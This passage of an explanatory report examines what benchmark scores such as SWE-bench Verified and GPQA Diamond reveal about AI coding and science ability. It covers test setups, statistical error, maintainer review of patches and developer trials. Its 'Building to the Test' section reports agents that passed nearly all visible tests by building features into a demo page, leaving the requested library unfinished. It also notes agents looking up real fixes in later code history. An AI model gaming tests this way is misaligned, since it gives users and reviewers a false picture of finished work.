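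Testers also haven't always used the same number of tasks. Epoch AI runs 484, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. A score of 75% on 477 tasks means the model solved about 358. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved. Testers usually leave tasks out because they won't run properly, and Epoch AI notes that agents in another test had solved 11 of the 16 tasks it leaves out at least once, so both extremes are unlikely.

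A potentially more serious problem is that an agent with access to later code can look up the real fix. Epoch AI deletes all version history after the original issue and blocks network access. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro dropped sharply when it cut off access to both later history and the network.

### Memory and servers

The computing resources available to an agent can also affect its score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic engineers ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest ended an attempt as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources for that task, while the loosest had no limit. From the strictest setting to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

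Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Tripling the memory allowance cut errors to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the memory cap cut errors by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science software, which uses up a small memory allowance before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory, so which approach looks better depends partly on how much memory the machine provides.

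Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. The company reports a significance test for the Terminal-Bench gain but not for this one, so the SWE-bench gain could be partly due to chance. Still, 1.54 points is almost twice the gap between first and third place in Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified results.

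Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model's online service slows down when it's busy, but they didn't measure this. They recommend doubting leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. That may be overcautious for SWE-bench if the setups differ only in memory, but it is reasonable given other possible differences and chance.

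GPQA Diamond involves no software environment, but scores can still depend on which company hosts the model. Epoch AI found that scores varied between hosting companies for every open model it tried. Some companies returned errors or cut answers short. In one case, a setting that controls how much the model reasons wasn't passed correctly to Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at the low, medium and high settings. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't normally do, so its regular results should vary less.

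### Sampling error

Even with a fixed setup, a model may do better or worse because of which questions happen to be on the test. Suppose the items are a random sample from a very large collection of similar ones. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* items right, its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in its score, is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score. For our two benchmarks, typical values are:

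- **95% on 198 GPQA Diamond questions:** √(0.95 × 0.05/198) is about 1.5 points, so the interval is about 3 points either way.
- **80% on 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks:** √(0.80 × 0.20/500) is about 1.8 points, so the interval is about 3.5 points either way.

The 3-point margin on GPQA Diamond amounts to about six questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is clearest at high scores. If a model gets 196 of 198 answers right, the formula's interval extends to an impossible 100.4%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, never exceeds 100%. For 188 correct answers, or 95%, it runs from about 91% to 97%, while the simple formula gives 92% to 98%. The correction is small at that level but matters more as scores approach 100%.

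These margins don't include the effects of scaffolds or memory, or mistakes in an answer key. They also depend on the items being a random, independent sample, which is true of neither benchmark. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so a model that is unusually good with Django does better on many tasks at once. Miller shows that related items can make the true standard error much larger, as on one reading test with many questions about each passage, where it was three times as large. A margin of 3.5 points is therefore probably too narrow for Python projects in general.

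### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models scored about 95% on separate sets of 198 questions, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.3 points either way. The margin is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, because a hard set tends to lower both scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that leading models' scores on individual questions typically have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be about 3 points.

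This is called a paired comparison. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. Suppose one model solves everything the other does and four more items. If the two were equally good, each of those four would be equally likely to favour either model, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight, so this result isn't strong evidence that one is better. The chance falls below the usual 5% threshold only when the models differ on at least six items and all of them favour the same model.

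The SWE-bench Verified leader's four-task lead over the third-placed model, from a single run of each, wouldn't establish that it was better, even if it solved every task that the third-placed model did. The evidence would be weaker still if the third-placed model solved some tasks that the leader missed.

Repeated runs make the comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems, in which the standard error is about 4 points with pairing alone and 1 to 2 points when pairing is combined with averages over many runs.

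### Developers' scores and independent reruns

Developers have an obvious incentive to report high scores. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with its own runs:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
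| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so only gaps of about 4 to 6 points or more would have been. The test is also less sensitive than it could be, because those standard errors include chance variation from the choice of questions. That variation shouldn't add to the gap, since both sides used the same 198 questions.

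Mistral's figure came from another tester, whose result the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven figures were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was just over one point. Developers may have used slightly better settings or reported a lucky run, or the difference may be chance. The table is good evidence against large exaggeration on GPQA Diamond, at least for these models, released between 2023 and 2025. It is weaker evidence for SWE-bench Verified, where a developer can raise a score far more by choosing a favourable scaffold.

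### The same agent, ten times

The study by Bjarnason and colleagues also shows how much an agent's score varies by chance. They tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They ran each combination on SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 task attempts in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

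Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose the most likely word every time, but the scores still varied. Small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change one word, and later steps build on that word. In two attempts at the same Django task, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first attempt searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

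A lower temperature can also change the score itself. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in nano-agent at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. This drop illustrates why Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier.

Averaging more runs reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from which questions or tasks the benchmark happens to include. Devstral-2's ten scores in nano-agent had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The sampling formula, which covers both sources of error, gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for a single run at that score. Unlimited repeats would therefore reduce the 95% margin of error only from about 4.2 points to 3.6. Testers would need more tasks to reduce it much further.

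Repeats help much more if the aim is only to find out which of two agents does better on these 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Claude Opus 5 used 1.09 million tokens per task in Vals AI's test, so 36 runs would take nearly 20 billion tokens for that model alone, which helps explain why testers often do only one run.

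### Average accuracy and consistency

An average doesn't show whether a model fails the same items every time or different ones. Here are three imaginary models with the same average, assuming that each try is independent:

| Model's chance of success | Average | All five tries right | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every item | 95% | 77% | Almost 100% |
| Certain on 90% of items, 50% on the rest | 95% | 90% | 99.7% |
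| Certain on 95% of items, zero on the rest | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The first model is useful when someone can spot a wrong answer and ask again. The third is better for work that nobody checks, especially if people can learn which kinds of items it fails. This is also why testers may repeat each task in private evaluations.

Real agents fall in between. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on an average try in nano-agent. It had a 76.2% chance of solving a task at least once in five tries, and a 49.1% chance of solving it every time. If it had had the same 63.5% chance on every task, it would have solved a task all five times only about 10% of the time, so it must have been very reliable on many tasks. DeepSWE-preview was less steady in R2E-Gym. It solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try and had a 15.5% chance of solving a task five times in a row.

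By the same reasoning, a high average limits how low the rate of repeated success can be. If a model's true average is 97%, its rate of five successes in a row must be between 86% and 97%. A single run can't show where in that range the model falls, which matters to a user who needs the same task done correctly every day.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency directly with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four closely related questions. The researchers had 18 models answer every question six times, then estimated each model's chance of getting all 16 answers right if it answered the four questions in a group four times each. The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% on this stricter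 measure.

Much of the fall to 86% comes from grading four different questions together. These models don't often change their answers to the same question, and they answered a given question correctly four times in a row 94% to 98% of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one try, 97.5% on four tries at the same question and 92.4% on all 16. When it failed a question, it usually failed it every time. A model that always missed the same 12 questions, each in a different group, and no others would score 97.8% on one try and 91.2% on all 16, even though its answers never varied.

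Kelly and colleagues still have good reason to call this unreliability, because a user who sees a model answer one version of a question correctly will expect it to answer a near-identical version correctly, and may not notice when it doesn't. Across all 18 models, about half of the failures on the strict measure came from questions that a model missed every time, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

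Reasoning effort affected consistency more than average accuracy. From the lowest to the highest effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 79.3% to 91.7% on a single try, and from 35.3% to 67.6% when it had to succeed on all 16 tries. A score at one effort setting therefore poorly predicts how reliable the model will be at another.

The failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People working without calculators or other tools correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried. But they saw only one question from each group and answered it once, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 right.

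## GPQA scores compared with other tests of scientific work

A model that scores 95% on GPQA Diamond in every run has still answered only fully stated questions with known answers and four options to choose from. Scientists rarely work under those conditions. Results from other tests that lack some of these features help show how much scientific expertise a score near 95% indicates.

### Without the answer options

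In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models GPQA Diamond questions without the answer options. Each model wrote its own answer, and a grader model checked whether it matched the official one. The best grader models agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other.

Many GPQA Diamond questions don't work without the answer options. Some need the options to show what kind of answer is wanted, and others have several correct answers. Two of the researchers rated all 198 questions on how specific they were and whether they had a single right answer. Only 126 met both criteria.

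On those 126 questions, accuracy was more than 20% lower without the answer options, and the best model scored 60%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft's WizardLM dropped sharply in the rankings, while some of OpenAI's models rose.

Lucky guesses explain only part of the fall. A model that can answer 60% of the questions unaided and guesses blindly on the rest would score 70% with four options. If the fall was 20 percentage points, the best model scored about 80% with options, so it picked the right option on half of the questions it couldn't answer unaided. This happens partly because models, as Chandak and colleagues noticed, usually solve the question first, then look for their answer among the options and try again if it isn't there. The options therefore help a model catch some of its mistakes, which is help that a scientist doing a new calculation doesn't have.

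The options alone can also give away the answer. The same researchers trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. GPQA's makers took steps to prevent this, but SuperGPQA, a larger set that other researchers wrote with help from language models, has the same problem. The small model scored 34% on it, where guessing would also give 10%.

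All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 60% isn't an estimate for current models. If seeing the answer options still helped a model correctly answer half of the questions it would otherwise miss, a model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond would score about 92% without the options.

### New physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 new problems in theoretical physics, without multiple-choice options. Specialists in the field contributed the problems, whose answers are unpublished and would be very hard to guess. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to need a new answer. None of the problems is an important open question, and a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less.

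One problem in *TheoPhysEval* is to find the Page time of a simplified model of a black hole, roughly the moment when information starts to come back out. The expected method is to find an earlier paper on a five-dimensional version, rework its equations for four dimensions, and write a program to solve them. Suvrat Raju, who co-wrote the earlier paper and *TheoPhysEval*, took about a day to solve the problem.

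The researchers ran five agents once on each problem with web search and once without. All of them could write and run code.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for under $3 each. With so few problems and only one run, its true success rate on problems like these could be as low as about 90%, which would still be very high. The result is the best evidence so far for Burnham's claim that success on GPQA should carry over to other self-contained problems. The model probably hadn't memorised the answers, but they could have leaked because some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

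Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right each time. GPQA Diamond's answer key could likewise be wrong on some of the questions where leading models disagree with it.

In Artificial Analysis' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash finished only about two questions behind GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond. On the new physics problems, with web search, it solved 15 fewer than GPT-6 Astra and none that GPT-6 Astra missed. For the Page time problem, it found the right paper but used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. The two tests also differ in setup, since the physics agents had tools and up to eight hours for most problems, and each model worked in a different scaffold. Even so, models that score near 95% on GPQA Diamond can evidently have very different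 abilities on harder problems.

### Broader questions and misplaced confidence

*TheoPhysEval* covers only theoretical physics. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from pure mathematics to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. About three-quarters require a short written answer, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options.

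The organisers first tried each question on several leading models and generally kept only those that the models failed, so early scores were very low. OpenAI's o1, which scored in the 70s on GPQA Diamond, got 8.0%. That score is a poor measure of how much science o1 knew, because the organisers had looked for questions that models of its generation couldn't answer.

Models also had to give a confidence level for each answer, which GPQA Diamond doesn't require. Across eight models, Phan and colleagues found a typical gap of 73 to 89 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The models often reported near certainty in wrong answers. The selection of questions probably widened the gap, because anyone looks overconfident on questions chosen for having fooled similar test-takers. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the confidence levels newer ones give may be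 more accurate.

GPQA Diamond scores a hesitant wrong answer the same as a confident one, so the score can't show whether a model expresses doubt when it is wrong. In a laboratory, a confident wrong answer is usually worse, because a colleague is less likely to check it.

### Designing experiments

In all of these tests, someone else has already turned the problem into a question with a definite answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead gave models a research goal and let them decide which experiments to run. Its eight AI research tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

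The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model and limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The researchers scored models on how efficiently they used computing time. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring every model and the experts on the other seven barely changed its result. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

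This is a much stronger sign of research ability than a GPQA score, because there was no answer key and a model had to learn from its own experiments. But the measure rewards speed. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

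The tasks also came with a quick, reliable score after each experiment, which researchers often don't have. Jaffe and Sherburn hid this score in versions of four tasks, and Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall wasn't statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the model, because the experts could see their scores.

The experts were still more careful about chance variation. In the strongest human runs the researchers reviewed, the expert first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

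Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. It found no such component in the experts' submissions either, so the result may reflect the tasks and time limits more than the models.

### Judging research proposals

Scientists have to decide which project is worth doing before they design experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

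The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Ratings from researchers outside the discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human performance. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leaders on GPQA Diamond, scored close to chance.

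Even the 60% score may be luck. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of skill, but both scores have the same wide margin of error.

The human figure is also less reliable than it looks. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. In the LessWrong comments on *TASTE*, one reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss their judgements. One of the benchmark's makers replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was long enough to form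 a considered opinion.

### Why the results diverge

Claude Opus 5 was about level with the best experts on the four *TasteVal* tasks used for the hidden-score comparison but close to chance on *TASTE*, so a difference in which models were tested doesn't fully explain the gap between the two benchmarks.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. A model that plans a poor experiment in *TasteVal* gets a poor score and can try something else. In *TASTE*, it judges each pair without finding out how the research would have gone. The answers counted as correct are researchers' opinions, not the results of finished projects, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right.

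Feedback also matters during training, because developers can train a model on huge numbers of tasks that software grades automatically, but experienced researchers can rate only a limited number of proposals. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers predicted that models would get much better at research with clear measures of success, but was uncertain whether this would carry over to research without them. *TheoPhysEval* and GPQA Diamond both have definite answers, so they test work of the first, easier kind.

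Models also seem to treat the choice between proposals too much like an exam question. In 18 of the pairs in *TASTE*, both proposals were written in response to the same question. Models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question, but they often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, since on an exam like GPQA Diamond, answering the question as set is all that counts.

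### Parts of science outside the exam

A GPQA Diamond score near 95% is good evidence that a model has broad scientific knowledge and can apply it to precise questions. It is much weaker evidence of scientific expertise in general, because the exam doesn't test many of the things scientists do.

One part of scientific work is choosing a problem. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics research, after someone has developed a theory, thought of a worthwhile question about it and found a way to turn that question into a calculation. If the calculation is too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is still interesting. In the group's experience, current agents aren't good at changing direction like this. When asked to suggest new problems, agents dwell on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. The group bases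 these impressions on its own work and on conversations, not measurements, and accepts that other researchers may have had different experiences.

None of these tests, including GPQA Diamond, involves laboratory work. A chemist who correctly predicts the product of a reaction still has to make it, purify it and, if the yield is low, find out why. An exam score does not show whether a model could help with a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument.

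Exam questions also include the information needed to answer them, while researchers often have to decide which data to trust. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores from models in *TasteVal*, the models had to devise their own tests of progress. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly tested its work on a part of its training data that it had set aside, and the results often predicted its real score poorly.

Long projects also require catching one's own mistakes. *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reports that its hardest category still separated models that could solve individual subtasks from agents that could complete a whole research workflow. On a set of linked problems in *TheoPhysEval* about the behaviour of electrons in materials, GLM 5.3 with web search got a sign wrong early on and carried the error through the later problems, which is the main reason it did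 worse with web search than without. On GPQA Diamond, the same error would have made only one answer wrong.

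## Passing patches judged by maintainers and in developers' daily work

In a real project, a patch that passes the tests still needs a maintainer's approval. METR's March 2026 study provides the most direct evidence on how often maintainers would approve passing patches.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, a tool for running tests. They reviewed 296 patches by AI agents on 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them and failed 31.

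METR put each patch into a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the bug report. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any other patch, and either accepted it or requested changes. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes. All the human fixes had been merged before, so METR treated the 32% rejection rate as a sign of how much reviewers' decisions vary and adjusted the models' results accordingly. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, half the human rate, the model's adjusted score is 50%.

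After this adjustment, maintainer acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. About 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, and the maintainers would have merged about 21%, so they rejected more than 60% of the passing patches as submitted.

The adjustment depends on only 47 human fixes, so the 68% human rate has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. If the true rate were 55%, the gap would still be about 17 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would be about 30.

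METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores, so maintainers' objections to final details don't explain the result.

### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a passing patch:

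- It didn't properly fix the bug, or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The Django login ticket can illustrate the last kind. If an agent replaced Augustin's two lines with a new 40-line class that did the same thing, the patch could pass every test, but a maintainer would very likely ask for the two lines instead.

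Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more tasks than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose, because many of the additional passing patches had poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

Better tests would catch only some of these problems, because ordinary tests don't check whether code is easy to read or fits the rest of the program. Wang and colleagues, cited by Gorinova and colleagues, found that 7.8% of passing patches fail other tests written by the projects' developers. That figure is far below the share of patches that METR's maintainers rejected, though the two aren't directly comparable because the patches came from different agents.

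### Limits of the study

The agents had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after review, and the 47 human fixes were finished versions, so the study doesn't compare people and AI fairly. Since a rejection meant only that the maintainer wanted changes, some rejected patches may have needed just a few more minutes of work to be accepted.

METR doesn't claim to have found a fixed limit on the models' ability. It thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems with style and project standards. This seems plausible, because a developer can explain a convention once and have the agent follow it from then on. It is less obvious that instructions would help with patches that didn't fix the bug.

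The reviews also differed from normal ones. Maintainers lacked the automatic checks that usually run on a new patch, although METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. They may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the human rate and make the agents look worse by comparison. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

Test scores seemed to rise 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer acceptance, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, and it falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the difference is reversed.

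### Newer models

A direct repeat with 2026 models is hard to find. Code quality was already improving between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so maintainers may now reject fewer than half of the passing patches from a model that scores 97%.

The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark built around the maintainer's decision to merge a patch. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the benchmark judges whether a patch is good enough to merge using hidden tests and a rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria. The maintainers write the rubrics, and their criteria include correct behaviour, style and project conventions.

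Scores below 50% on FrontierCode 2.0 show that current models still often fall short of such a standard on hard tasks, but not how well the same models' patches would meet it on the mostly small bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and Epoch AI says it doesn't yet have enough information to judge the benchmark's quality.

Gorinova and colleagues cite a dataset of 456,000 pull requests by agents in 61,000 code repositories, where acceptance rates range from 35% to 64%. These rates are only a rough measure of patch quality, because maintainers turn down some good patches when they don't want the change and merge some initially poor ones after revisions.

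### Lucky passes

Two agents can also reach the same passing patch in different ways. One may find the cause, fix it and check the result, while the other repeats similar edits until something works. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents get a "lucky pass", their term for a pass achieved through poor work.

They collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in the same scaffold. On 47 of the tasks, at least five runs passed, which was enough to compare. Their software labelled each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It then scored each run on its overlap with other successful runs on the same task, and on whether the agent worked in a sensible order.

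Of the 1,136 passing runs on these tasks, 20.2% were "ideal", 69.1% "solid" and 10.7% "lucky". The 122 lucky passes fall into five types:

| Type | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated poorly planned attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | Made part of the change, and the tests missed the rest |
| Small and unchecked | 19 | Made a quick fix without testing it |
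| Valid but unusual | 15 | Took a different route from the other successful runs |
| Too much exploration | 5 | Searched for a long time without focus |

The 10.7% is sensitive to the researchers' choice of cut-off. They chose the one that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot, then applied it to a slightly different score. "Lucky" is also a poor name for some of these runs. The 15 valid but unusual ones may be good work, and an agent may not need tests to fix an easy bug correctly.

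The incomplete fixes, which make up 3.6% of all passes, are the most worrying for someone who uses the code. But the software classified them as incomplete because they overlapped little with other solutions, and a maintainer reading the patches might disagree in some cases.

The share of lucky passes varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9% of its runs, and only 0.5% of those passes were lucky. Its successor, Opus 4.6, passed 77.3%, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky, and it produced a disproportionate number of the small, unchecked fixes. GPT-4.1 had the highest share of lucky passes, at 23.2%. An agent that skips checks may succeed on a four-line fix but cause problems in a larger change, and a pass rate doesn't distinguish it from a more careful agent.

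### Work built to satisfy visible tests

SWE-bench Verified hides its tests, but at work an agent can usually run the tests and revise its code until they pass. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied how this affects the finished product. They asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table, written for the web toolkit React, as a library for Angular, another web toolkit. They told the agents to deliver reusable parts that other programs could use, not a one-off demo.

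A set of 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. The tests could run only on a demo page that displayed the table. The researchers used two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, inside GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Each model did the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total:

- The agent had no access to the tests.
- The agent could run the tests, with a warning that they were an aid and not the goal.
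- The agent could run the tests, without that warning.

Agents could never read the tests' code, only the names and results. Without access, they built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. They wrote some tests of their own, but these didn't cover how the table behaved when someone used it.

With access, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. But in seven of those 11 runs, the agent had written at least one major feature, such as sorting or resizing, directly into the demo, and the library's version of that feature was either missing or unused. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single 1,758-line file instead of a library and still passed 221 tests.

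To confirm this, Ma and colleagues switched off parts of the finished libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled, because the demo had its own copy. In a Claude run whose demo used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Claude connected the library properly in all three runs with the warning and in one of three without it, so the warning may have helped. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in every run where it used the tests, with or without the warning. These differences could easily be due to chance, since each condition had three runs, and the instructions without the warning also differed in other ways.

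The experiment covered only one task, two models and one product, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Its design also made the shortcut unusually easy, since nothing checked whether the demo used the library. But it shows that strong agents can pass nearly every test and still fail to deliver what someone asked for. Claude also wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run when it had no access to the tests, and none when it had access.

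### Experienced developers with and without AI

These studies all evaluate what an agent produces alone. From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of developers using AI on their own work. It recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they planned to do, most meant to take an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools.

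Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR says the result surprised its researchers and other experts, partly because the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help. METR suggests that the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

Suppose a developer needs an hour to fix a bug by hand. Giving it to an agent and reviewing the patch takes 15 minutes, and if the patch is unusable, the developer then fixes the bug by hand. If 56% of patches are usable, the average share that passed the tests in METR's maintainer study, the job takes about 41 minutes on average. If only 21% are usable, the share that maintainers would have merged as submitted, it takes about 62 minutes, and the developer would be better off without AI. Developers can often repair a bad patch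 instead of starting again, so the real loss should be smaller, but reviewing a complicated patch can take much longer than 15 minutes.

### Why the slowdown may no longer hold

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results in February:

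| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point towards a speed-up, though neither confidence interval rules out zero effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI saves the most time.

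Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more developers. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, in which case comparing only the times is misleading.

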